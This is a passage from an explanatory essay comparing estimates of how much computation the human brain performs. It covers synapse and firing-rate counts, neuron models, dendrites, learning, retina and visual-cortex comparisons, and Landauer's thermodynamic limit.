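3. Ions leak even when a cell is silent, and making up for the leaks in neurons and their supporting cells takes 1.3 × 10^21. About 3.9 × 10^20 molecules per minute remain for spikes.
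4. One spike costs the pumps about 2.2 × 10^9 molecules. More than half of this pays for the currents that the spike sets off in other cells, since the average neuron makes about 17,500 synapses.
5. Dividing what remains by the cost of a spike, and then by 19 billion neurons, gives 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or about one spike every six seconds.

Merkle's rate of 10 spikes per second looks impossible on this account. At an average of 1.8 spikes per second, the neocortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body.

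Individual neurons can still fire quickly, and in monkeys doing a task, some briefly reach 100 spikes per second. If a strong signal means ten spikes within 200 milliseconds, Lennie's budget allows about one neuron in 312 to send one at any moment, provided the others stay silent. The brain's total energy use hardly changes with ordinary mental activity, so a computer sized for the brain's average activity wouldn't need extra capacity for moments when the whole brain became many times busier.

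The weak point is the third step, where Lennie subtracts one large number from another that is only slightly larger. If the pumps used 40% of the energy instead of 50%, almost nothing would remain and the rate would fall to 0.02. At 60% it would rise to 0.30. The highest published figure for glucose consumption gives a rate of 0.51. Lennie also changed several assumptions at once to lower the energy each spike uses or raise the energy available, and the rate still reached only 0.94.

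Lennie had to scale the cost of a spike up from an analysis of rat neurons. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) expresses little confidence in that scaling and notes that other researchers assign far more of the brain's energy to signalling, up to 80% of the total in mammalian cortex. Lennie assigns 13% to the ionic costs of spikes. But even if nearly all the energy went on spikes, the rate would be only about eight times higher, or roughly 1.3 per second. (AI Impacts also suspects a small slip, because Lennie gives the cost of a spike as 2.4 × 10^9 molecules in one place and 2.2 × 10^9 in another. The larger number includes releasing and recycling neurotransmitter, which the ion pumps don't pay for, so both are correct.)

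Recordings from living brains often suggest higher rates. The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10 spikes per second, and *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, a 2017 paper that draws largely on rodent data, gives average rates of 1.5 to 4. Two things suggest that these figures are too high for people. First, electrode recordings tend to pick up the cells that fire most. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them. Second, a spike uses about 3.3 times as much energy in human cortex as in rat cortex, while human cortex consumes only a third as much glucose per gram.

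Lennie's figure covers only the neocortex, which has 19 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and the average may differ elsewhere. A 2025 article on low-power computing, *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*, gives a rough average of 1 spike per second for the whole brain, also based on an energy budget, and notes that neurons near the senses fire much more often than those in higher cortical areas. This average is at the top of Carlsmith's range, so it gives no reason to change the range. Carlsmith considers an average of 10 possible, but Lennie's figure would have to be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

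If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times per second rather than 10, Merkle's estimate falls from 10^16 synapse operations per second to between 10^14 and 10^15. At the same rates, Kurzweil's 10^14 connections give 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second. The brain might still need 10^16 FLOP/s, for example if 10^15 synapses each receive 1 spike per second and each spike requires 10 FLOP. But that figure depends on how much computation a spike requires, and neither Merkle's estimate nor Kurzweil's provides evidence about that.

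The brain's energy supply may also limit how far the number of synapses and the firing rate can rise together, a possibility Carlsmith raises in a note. Tripling the number of synapses in Lennie's calculation, with everything else unchanged, roughly doubles the energy each spike uses and halves the firing rate the brain can sustain. The number of spikes arriving at synapses then rises by only about 50%. Carlsmith's high end combines the largest number of synapses with the highest rate, and a brain may not have enough energy for both.

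### Why agreement between the estimates proves little

Carlsmith collects results from the many authors who have done this calculation. Besides Merkle and Kurzweil, they include the nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark.

| Author | Synapses | Spikes per synapse per second | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 synapse operations |
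| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 10^14 bits |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | about 10^17 operations, at 5 bits per spike |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 calculations |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 FLOP |

The last column mixes different units. Freitas, for example, then divided his figure in bits by 64, the number of bits used to store a number in the largest supercomputers of the time, to get about 10^12 FLOP/s. The results in Carlsmith's full list range from about 10^12 to 10^17, mainly because the authors chose different numbers of synapses and different firing rates.

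Two of these estimates may agree because they rely on the same textbooks, or because two errors cancelled, as with Merkle and Kurzweil. Neither kind of agreement supports their shared assumption that spikes arriving at synapses are the right thing to count and that each is worth only a few operations. If dendrites or learning require much more computation than this, all the estimates are too low. Carlsmith makes the same point when he calls the estimates' helpfulness "strongly correlated".

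Some estimates that look independent use the same count of spikes through synapses. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* puts the brain at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a supercomputer can follow links through a network. Carlsmith reports the group's estimates of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and an average firing rate of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Multiplying the two low values together and the two high values together gives exactly the published range. The TEPS figure is therefore the same count in a different unit and can't serve as a check on it.

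Lennie's argument uses measurements of energy use, which the older estimates ignored. But it tests only the firing rate. Even if we knew the number of spikes per second, each spike's arrival at a synapse could still require 1 FLOP or 1,000.

### A 2026 paper that still uses 10^16

The higher figure remains in use. Sharma estimates how much machine computation a civilisation could run on its energy supply, then converts the result into a number of human brains to make it easier to picture. Sharma assumes 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, with an uncertainty of at least one order of magnitude in each direction, and gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17. Carlsmith's mechanistic range extends a hundred times below the bottom of that range.

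Sharma gives two explanations of the 10^16 figure that don't fit together well. The first follows reviews that count events at synapses as floating point operations and then adjust for the roughly 95% of neural energy that goes on communication. Sharma doesn't show the adjustment, and it isn't clear why the division of energy should determine the number of FLOP. In the second, counting only spikes that cross synapses gives the low end, 10^15, and processes in dendrites and supporting cells raise the estimate. That makes 10^16 a synapse count with a tenfold allowance for everything else, which is reasonable as a guess. The paper is less careful about neuroscience than about computer hardware. For example, it reports 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse, but the study it cites found at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 states.

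None of this weakens Sharma's argument much, which uses the brain as a yardstick and doesn't claim that 10^16 FLOP/s would reproduce a human mind. Sharma calculates that all the energy people now use could support about 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, or two billion brains at 10^16 each. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15, it would be twenty billion brains. Sharma's 10^16 describes the brain's own computation, so it doesn't corroborate Cotra's threshold for machines, though the number is the same.

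## What the synapse count leaves out

Counting the spikes that arrive at synapses gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, but it leaves out much of what the brain does. Incoming signals interact in the dendrites, and the result determines whether the neuron fires. Experience changes the strength of synapses. Cells also influence each other through diffusing chemicals and direct electrical contacts. Carlsmith thinks none of this is likely to push the total much above 10^17, though for several of these processes he relies largely on what neuroscientists tend to assume.

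A process can matter a great deal to the brain and still take little computation to simulate. If a chemical makes a whole region of cortex more alert, for example, a program might represent it with one slowly changing number. The question for each process is how much arithmetic it adds.

### When a neuron fires

A model of the brain also has to work out when each neuron fires, which can take as much computation as the synapses do, even though there are 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons. The synapse count includes arithmetic only when a spike arrives, about once per second at most, whereas neuron models typically recalculate a cell's voltage at least 1,000 times per second.

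The cost depends on the model. An integrate-and-fire model adds incoming signals to a running total, often one that leaks away over time, and registers a spike when the total passes a threshold. The Hodgkin-Huxley model also calculates how the channels for different ions open and close, using several differential equations. Izhikevich estimated the cost of both in 2004, and Carlsmith multiplies such figures by 10^11 neurons:

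| Model of firing | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unit from an artificial neural network, updated every 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Integrate-and-fire | 5,000 to 13,000 | 5 × 10^14 to 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Izhikevich's own model | 13,000 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^17 |

The simplest integrate-and-fire models can't reproduce some common behaviour, such as a neuron firing more slowly as a stimulus continues. Izhikevich says his model can, with about the same amount of computation, and Carlsmith uses it as his default. Carlsmith bases his high figure on the Hodgkin-Huxley model but thinks this is more than the tasks require.

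Even that figure assumes a program has to run the equations continuously. Sarpeshkar appears to count the 1,200 FLOP needed for one millisecond of the Hodgkin-Huxley model only when a neuron fires. At one spike per second, the total for the brain would be about 10^14 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the figure in the table. Christiano likewise suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a period and then calculate all its spikes for that period together.

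Simple models predict spikes fairly well under some conditions. One matched 96% of the spikes of a more detailed simulated neuron to within two milliseconds. Real cells are harder to predict. Another simple model predicted about 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cortex, and 82% of those of a second cell type. Experimenters in such tests often inject current straight into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites. No one knows how accurate the predictions need to be. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting the volume and turn-taking in a conversation, which someone could do well without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

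A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters suggests that a model need not copy every biological detail. The circuit produces rhythms that control muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of the circuit and found that very different settings produced similar rhythms. But Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biology also lets it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models can't reproduce.

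Artificial neural networks provide a less direct reason to expect simplicity. Their units descend from the perceptron, which was based on what neuroscientists knew in the 1950s, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). Networks of these crude units perform complex tasks, so such tasks don't require complicated units. Biological neurons may still do more than these units, in which case a machine with simple units would need more of them.

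### Dendrites

Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, though many simple models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies.

Dario Amodei gave Carlsmith an argument that dendrites add only a limited amount of computation. Suppose that a branch adds up its inputs and then applies a non-linear function, meaning one whose output is not simply proportional to its input. If an addition takes one FLOP and the non-linear function takes ten, a neuron with 1,000 inputs costs:

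- Without branches: 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP
- With ten branches of 100 inputs each: 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

Dendritic branches add only 11% to the computation. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more branch functions than inputs, so the computation can rise at most about elevenfold.

This calculation assumes that the program adds up all 1,000 inputs at every step, but in a count based on spikes, it adds only the spikes that arrive. If each synapse receives one spike per second, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives an average of one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to add. If the neuron has 100 branches, and the program recalculates a ten-FLOP function for each of them every millisecond, the dendrites take 1,000 FLOP per millisecond. That is about 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, as much as the Hodgkin-Huxley model requires. Amodei's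 argument is therefore much weaker support for the synapse count than it first appears.

### A network that imitates one neuron

An experiment at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem suggests that the computation required could be far higher. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tested how large an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron. They fed random spikes to a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from the rat cortex and recorded its output. They then trained networks to predict, from the recent input, whether the simulated cell would fire in each millisecond.

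A network with a single hidden unit was enough to fit an integrate-and-fire neuron. A good fit to the pyramidal cell required a network of seven layers, each with 128 channels, that applied learned filters to a sliding window of recent input. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't, this network would assign a higher spike probability to the first about 99% of the time. It also accounted for 94.6% of the variance in the voltage at the cell body.

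Carlsmith estimates that the network performs about ten million multiplications and ten million additions per millisecond of simulated time. That is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, two million times his central estimate for the brain.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapse that open channels in the receiving cell. The current through these channels depends on the local voltage, so the effect of a spike at one synapse depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed this feature from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units fitted it just as well.

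The size of the network doesn't measure how much the neuron computes. A general-purpose network has to learn from examples what a more suitable model might express in a few equations. Beniaguev and colleagues call their network's size an upper bound, because their training may have missed a smaller network that works. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) reported a biologically inspired model that accurately matches the spikes of a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell with a few thousand adjustable parameters instead of millions. If a program uses each of 5,000 parameters once per millisecond, at two FLOP per use, it needs 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron and 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain. This rough estimate is 2,000 times lower than the earlier one, but still ten times the top of the range from the synapse count.

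Some of the arithmetic in the larger network is also unnecessary. More than half of it happens in the first layer, which multiplies every input by its weights even when no spike has arrived. At one spike per second per synapse, about 99.9% of those multiplications are by zero. Skipping them would cut the network's total computation by a factor of two or three.

Even if predicting a neuron did require a huge network, the neuron might not be able to do what the network can do. As Carlsmith points out, forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't perform a supercomputer's other computations. Beniaguev and colleagues propose testing this directly by teaching a single neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures. Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could do it.

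The experiment could also underestimate the computation needed to match a real neuron, because it imitates a simulated cell that does not learn, and a real neuron may be more complicated. Carlsmith gave the result limited weight partly because it was new and unpublished. A journal has since published it as *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), but his other reasons still apply, and the smaller model of 2023 strengthens them.

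### Learning

The synapse count treats the strength of each synapse as fixed, so it leaves out the computation needed for learning. Tying a shoe takes little learning once a person knows how, but brains also learn new jobs, so an estimate that covers every task has to include learning.

Some of the changes are too rare to add much computation. In adult mice, only 3–5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Synaptic weights change more often. Under Hebbian rules, the classic account of these changes, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the cells on either side of it. One update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the usual method in machine learning, adjusts each weight according to its contribution to the error, and adding it roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Neuroscientists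 disagree about whether the brain does anything like gradient descent.

Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a more elaborate model in 2016. A synapse that changes more easily learns more but loses old memories sooner. Their model addresses this tradeoff by giving each synapse several interacting variables that change at different speeds. Carlsmith guesses, with little confidence, that this takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as keeping one number per synapse.

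He allows up to 100 FLOP for learning per spike through a synapse, the same as for transmitting the spike, and several experts thought 1 to 100 was reasonable. The high figures for transmission, firing and learning add up to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which he rounds to 10^17.

Learning could take more computation if the brain adjusts more than its synapses. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that it may also tune its ion channels, which greatly outnumber synapses. Timing could add to the computation too. In one form of learning, the change in a synapse depends on whether one cell fires a few milliseconds before or after another, so a model may have to track both cells closely even if the synapse's strength rarely changes. Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate, but he argues that a high number shouldn't be the best guess just because it can't be ruled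 out.

### Neuromodulators, glia and gap junctions

Neuromodulators are chemicals that regulate the activity of groups of neurons, and many spread through the space between cells. They clearly affect what people do, but most act slowly and imprecisely. A nerve ending may fire several hundred times before it releases one packet of a neuropeptide, a common kind of neuromodulator. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Carlsmith that such global signals may be very important but add little computation.

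Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also help process information. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes build up a record of failed actions and then trigger a change of behaviour. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if each glial cell needed as much computation as a neuron, including glia would only about double the computation needed to model the brain's cells. By one estimate, a glial cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that it does less processing. But by another estimate, a single human astrocyte is linked to about two million synapses, so comparing cell numbers may be misleading.

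Gap junctions are channels that join two cells directly and pass electrical signals between them in a fraction of a millisecond. One expert suggested modelling them as synapses that update at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, each would need a thousand updates per second, compared with about one for an ordinary synapse. Unless gap junctions are at least a thousand times rarer than synapses, their updates would outnumber the spikes arriving at synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because experts seem to consider their role minor. This is a weaker reason than he has for leaving out neuromodulators or glia, where he can also cite slow signals or low energy use.

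### Counting events and counting time-steps

Many of the higher estimates come from simulations that update every synapse each millisecond, for a total of 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. Whether a model needs these updates depends on what happens at a synapse between spikes. If the effect of a spike simply fades at a fixed rate, a program can ignore the synapse until the next spike and then calculate in one step how far the effect has faded. This shortcut fails if something else alters the effect before then, as happens with NMDA receptors when activity at neighbouring synapses changes the voltage. Estimating computation by counting the spikes that reach synapses is therefore safest for neurons with simple dendrites. Complicated dendrites may require both more updates and more arithmetic per update.

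The length of the time step also matters. Chris Eliasmith, who builds brain models that recognise digits and predict sequences, typically uses steps of one millisecond. But neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, and simulating the whole brain in steps that short would take 10^19 to 10^20 updates per second. Carlsmith thinks such precision may be rare, or may come from combining many less precise signals.

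### Estimates of 10^21 and above

In a 2015 blog post, the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computation at about 10^21 FLOP/s. He argues that spikes in dendrites make a single neuron resemble a small convolutional network, a type often used to recognise images. He calls his figure a lower bound because it largely ignores the proteins and genes inside the cell. He concludes from this that a technological singularity, a runaway advance driven by superhuman AI, is unlikely this century.

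Dettmers's starting figures don't fit together. Ten trillion synapses among 86 billion neurons is about 116 per neuron, but he also gives averages of 5,000 to 25,000 per neuron. He also claims that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, does almost all the computation, while the cerebrum performs almost all the important functions. A very small number of people have no cerebellum. Some reportedly have only mild effects on their intelligence, though others have severe impairments. If he is right about where the computation happens, a machine might do many cognitive tasks with far less than 10^21 FLOP/s.

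Carlsmith lists two other estimates of 10^21, one based on proteins and the other on microtubules, which form part of a cell's internal skeleton. These estimates count different things, so their agreement with each other and with Dettmers's estimate looks like a coincidence.

The widest range comes from Sandberg and Bostrom, whose 10^43 FLOP/s for single molecules is the highest of several estimates at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports these figures:

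| What the emulation represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Networks of spiking neurons | 10^18 |
| The metabolome, the small molecules involved in a cell's chemistry | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

These rough figures show how much computation each level of detail would require, but they are not evidence that the brain's performance depends on that detail. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, a small group of enthusiasts seemed to agree that the right level lay somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome, two levels whose computing requirements differ by seven orders of magnitude.

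### Why simulating a brain takes more than matching it

Simulating a brain without understanding it means copying everything that might matter, which can take more computation than replacing parts of it with more efficient methods that give the same results. Carlsmith illustrates this with a V100 GPU, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times what it performs.

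Something similar may be true of a neuron that helps locusts jump clear of approaching objects. Researchers think that electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body carry out operations such as logarithms and multiplication. A faithful simulation would model all these processes, but a program that only has to trigger the jump can do the multiplication directly.

The brain may also use many neurons where a computer needs one number. One study suggests that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. The neuroscientist Markus Meister thinks that the brain uses many neurons to represent the same variable because single neurons are too noisy, a problem that digital chips don't have. If so, a machine could need much less computation than the synapse count implies. However, laboratory animals usually perform simple tasks, and neural activity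 might vary in more ways during harder ones.

A simulation might reproduce the brain's activity without matching its performance. Dettmers complains that researchers test brain simulations by comparing the simulated signals with recordings, which doesn't show whether the simulation can recognise anything. He thinks a simulated visual system would be informative about AI progress if it did well on standard image-recognition tests.

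### Simple or complex by default

In most of the brain, neuroscientists don't know what task a circuit performs, so they can't check whether a model of the circuit would perform it. Their estimates therefore depend heavily on their default assumptions. Some start with a simple model that has worked elsewhere and add detail only if the evidence calls for it. Zador, for instance, thinks that something like integrate-and-fire neurons is adequate. Others want evidence before they leave out any of the cell's complexity. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate *C. elegans*, thinks it best to plan for the worst case while the question remains open.

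Someone who expects complexity can cite the seven-layer network as evidence of how much simple models miss, while someone who expects simplicity can reply that much of that complexity came from the choice of network, as the smaller model that followed showed. Those who expect simplicity can also point to the circuits that simple models describe well. Those who expect complexity can answer that researchers succeeded with those circuits because they were simple. Another explanation, which Carlsmith suggests, is that those circuits are often the easiest to observe and stimulate.

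Carlsmith also distinguishes between how neuroscientists should work and how someone should bet on what they will find. A researcher may need to model every ion channel to learn which ones matter, and still expect that most don't. He bets on simplicity, partly because he believes most computational neuroscientists with a view on the question would too. But he acknowledges that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards lower figures. Many of them said that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, are partly shaped by training, gut feeling or the wish for one's own research to be important.

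Larson suggested that researchers could get better evidence by building a simulation of a simple nervous system. If the simulation worked, they would know that its level of detail was enough, and they could then remove detail step by step to find out how much was necessary.

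## Checks from brain regions, energy and communication

Estimates that start from synapses depend on how much of a neuron's detail matters, which no one can settle yet. Other methods avoid that question. Some researchers take a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, work out how much computation the machine uses, and scale up to the whole brain. Others use the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit on how much it could be computing, or compare how fast brains and computers move information. Each of these methods has its own doubtful step.

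### The retina

The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does more than record light. Its circuits compare neighbouring points and successive moments, and about a million nerve fibres carry the results to the brain, each reporting on one small patch of the image. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that a program takes about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. His calculation was:

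1,000,000 patches × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

He chose ten images per second because people can't distinguish separate images that arrive faster than that. He acknowledged that people notice flicker up to about 50 flashes per second, and using 50 would make the result five times higher. He then multiplied the retina's figure by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, to get 10^14 for the whole brain.

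Size is only one way to scale up from the retina to the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier version in which he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later preferred size because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg objected that the two tissues differ too much in structure to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons. Carlsmith lists other possible ratios. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 10^5 to 10^6 times as many synapses, and it uses about 4,000 times as much energy. The retina's weight is also uncertain, since Moravec used 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar 0.4. Depending on the ratio, an estimate of 10^9 for the retina gives between 10^12 and 10^15 for the brain.

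Moravec's robot programs also did less than a retina. A retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, adapts to changes in lighting, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. Newer models try to capture all of this by predicting the spikes that the retina's output cells (ganglion cells) send to the brain. Batty and colleagues built such a network from recordings of primate cells in 2017, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues built one from salamander cells in 2019. Carlsmith estimates that the salamander model needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per ganglion cell and the primate model about 10^8, whereas Moravec allowed 1,000 instructions per second per cell. With a million ganglion cells, the retina would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 for the whole brain.

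These higher figures are uncertain. Most of the arithmetic in the salamander model happens in its first layer, which processes the image once for all the cells. Carlsmith assumes that 2,500 cells share one network. In a typical experiment only 5 to 15 do, and the model then uses about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell, two hundred times more. The models may also use far more computation than the task requires. The salamander model uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s on black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels, about twice what an efficient image classifier needs to recognise objects in ten much larger colour images per second.

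We can roughly test the synapse count on the retina. Sarpeshkar estimates that it has about 10^9 synapses, so Moravec's figure is about one instruction per synapse per second. The synapse count's middle values, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike, give 3 FLOP per synapse per second, while the spike-predicting networks imply 10,000 to 100,000. Moravec chose the right kind of target, because the existence proof only requires a machine to do the retina's job, but he left out several of the retina's functions. Including them would have to multiply his figure by at least 10,000 to match the spike-predicting networks, which would be surprising if he was right about edges and movement.

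It is also unclear how well the retina represents the rest of the brain. It has fewer connections and less feedback than the cortex, and it must be thin and transparent enough to let light through. Moravec thought it probably does more computation for its size than most brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival. Several retina specialists told Carlsmith that scaling up from it was fairly reasonable. The most worrying difference is that the retina seems to learn less than the rest of the brain, and learning is one of the largest uncertainties in the synapse count.

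The retina's advantage is that neuroscientists know what it is for. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister doubts that they will be able to assign a function to each small area of the brain, because the areas are so heavily interconnected that a signal injected into one turns up in many others. This is a serious problem for estimates that start from the cortex, but Meister considers it less of a problem for the retina, which is the source of all visual input.

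### The visual cortex

The visual cortex processes signals from the eyes. Carlsmith compares it with EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its top five guesses include the right category about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person's do. The network uses 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images per second, so running it at that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

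The estimate for the whole brain then takes two more numbers:

Brain FLOP/s = 10^10 × extra computation to reach human level ÷ share of the brain that does the same job

| Case | Share of the brain | Extra computation | Brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

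The extra computation is necessary because classifiers in 2020 fell short of people in several ways. People can probably recognise more than 10,000 kinds of object, and the eye sends the brain more detail than a classifier receives. Classifiers' performance also dropped by 40–45% on ObjectNet, a set of images designed to be less predictable than the usual ones. A model that did better on such images used about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith admits pulling the factor of 1,000 "out of thin air".

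The share of the brain is harder to justify. Image classifiers resemble the visual cortex in some respects, such as containing units that respond to edges, curves and colours. In 2019 Cadena and colleagues used a classifier to predict the spikes of neurons in V1, the first area of a monkey's cortex to process visual signals. The image made a substantial difference to only about half of the neurons they recorded, and it accounted for only about 28% of the variation in those neurons' spikes. The classifier explained about half of that 28%. Multiplying the three figures gives 7%, one rough measure of how much of V1's activity the classifier captures. Carlsmith uses only 1% of V1 in his high case.

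The other 93% could be noise or work that a classifier doesn't do. A mouse's own movements, for example, affect the same V1 neurons that respond to images. Carlsmith worries that asking what share of the visual cortex a classifier matches may be like asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, in which case more careful measurement wouldn't help.

The result also depends on the choice of task. EfficientDet-D7, a network that finds and labels several objects in one image, uses about 300 times as many FLOP per image as EfficientNet-B2. If Carlsmith had started from EfficientDet-D7 and kept the same shares, every result in the table would be more than two orders of magnitude higher.

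With inputs this uncertain, the method is consistent with almost any figure between 10^12 and 10^19, so its agreement with the synapse range of 10^13 to 10^17 is weak evidence for that range. The method does count against the highest estimates. If the brain needed 10^21 FLOP/s, then even if only 0.003% of it does what the classifier does, recognising objects as well as people do would take three million times the classifier's computation. Carlsmith concludes only that the synapse range is probably not much too low.

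### Speech recognition and translation

The engineer Eric Drexler compared several deep learning systems with brain functions in 2019 and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. Carlsmith reports two of the comparisons:

| Task | System | FLOP/s | Share of the brain | Brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech | Baidu's Deep Speech 2 | 10^9 | more than 0.1% | 10^12 |
| Translating one sentence per second | Google Neural Machine Translation | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |

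Drexler's threshold is therefore 100 to 1,000 times higher than these two comparisons require. He needed some margin because each result depends on the claim that the system matches a person. Google's system had reportedly approached human quality, but it translated each sentence separately, while a human translator also uses the earlier sentences. If matching a human translator takes a hundred times more computation, the second comparison gives 10^15, which leaves no margin.

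The choice of tasks may also make the results too low. Researchers can make this comparison only for tasks that machines already do about as well as people, and machines probably mastered the tasks that need the least computation first. In 2019, for example, researchers could not use writing a good review of a scientific paper, because machines could not yet do it.

Brains are also very inefficient at some tasks. Suppose a person takes ten minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally, using a tenth of the brain. A computer can do the same multiplication with one FLOP, so Drexler's method would estimate the whole brain's capacity at one FLOP per minute. Carlsmith makes the same point about multiplication and board games, and thinks recognising objects is a better test because animals have always had to find food and notice predators. Understanding speech is probably a good test for the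 same reason, but translation is more doubtful.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Comparisons with brain regions can't rule out that some part of the brain does far more computation than the parts people have studied. An upper limit from physics would cover the whole brain at once. Some physical limits are too high to be useful. One calculation allows a one-kilogram computer 5 × 10^50 operations per second, with a memory that resembles a thermonuclear explosion. A lower limit comes from a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, which concerns the heat a computer must give off when it erases information:

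1. A memory cell holds one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. To erase the bit is to set the cell to 0 whatever it held before.
2. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. It equals k × ln(number of states), where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Erasure reduces the possible states from two to one, so the cell's entropy falls by k × ln 2.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the cell and its surroundings can't fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k × ln 2.
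4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy of Q/T when they absorb an amount of heat Q. So Q must be at least k × T × ln 2.

The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, so erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses at most about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. With 10 watts, *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) gets about 3 × 10^21 bits per second.

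In 2016 Sandberg published a limit of 1.6 × 10^22, more than twice as high. Carlsmith traces the difference to the energy needed for one erasure, which Sandberg puts at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. Sandberg probably got this value by using the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) in the formula instead of the natural logarithm (0.693). The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

### From erasures to FLOP

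If the brain did arithmetic the way a computer does, a limit on bit erasures would also limit its FLOP/s. An 8-bit FLOP turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least 8 bits. At 7 × 10^21 erasures per second, the maximum would be about 10^21 FLOP/s. The most efficient digital multiplier design Carlsmith cites also erases intermediate results, about 500 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

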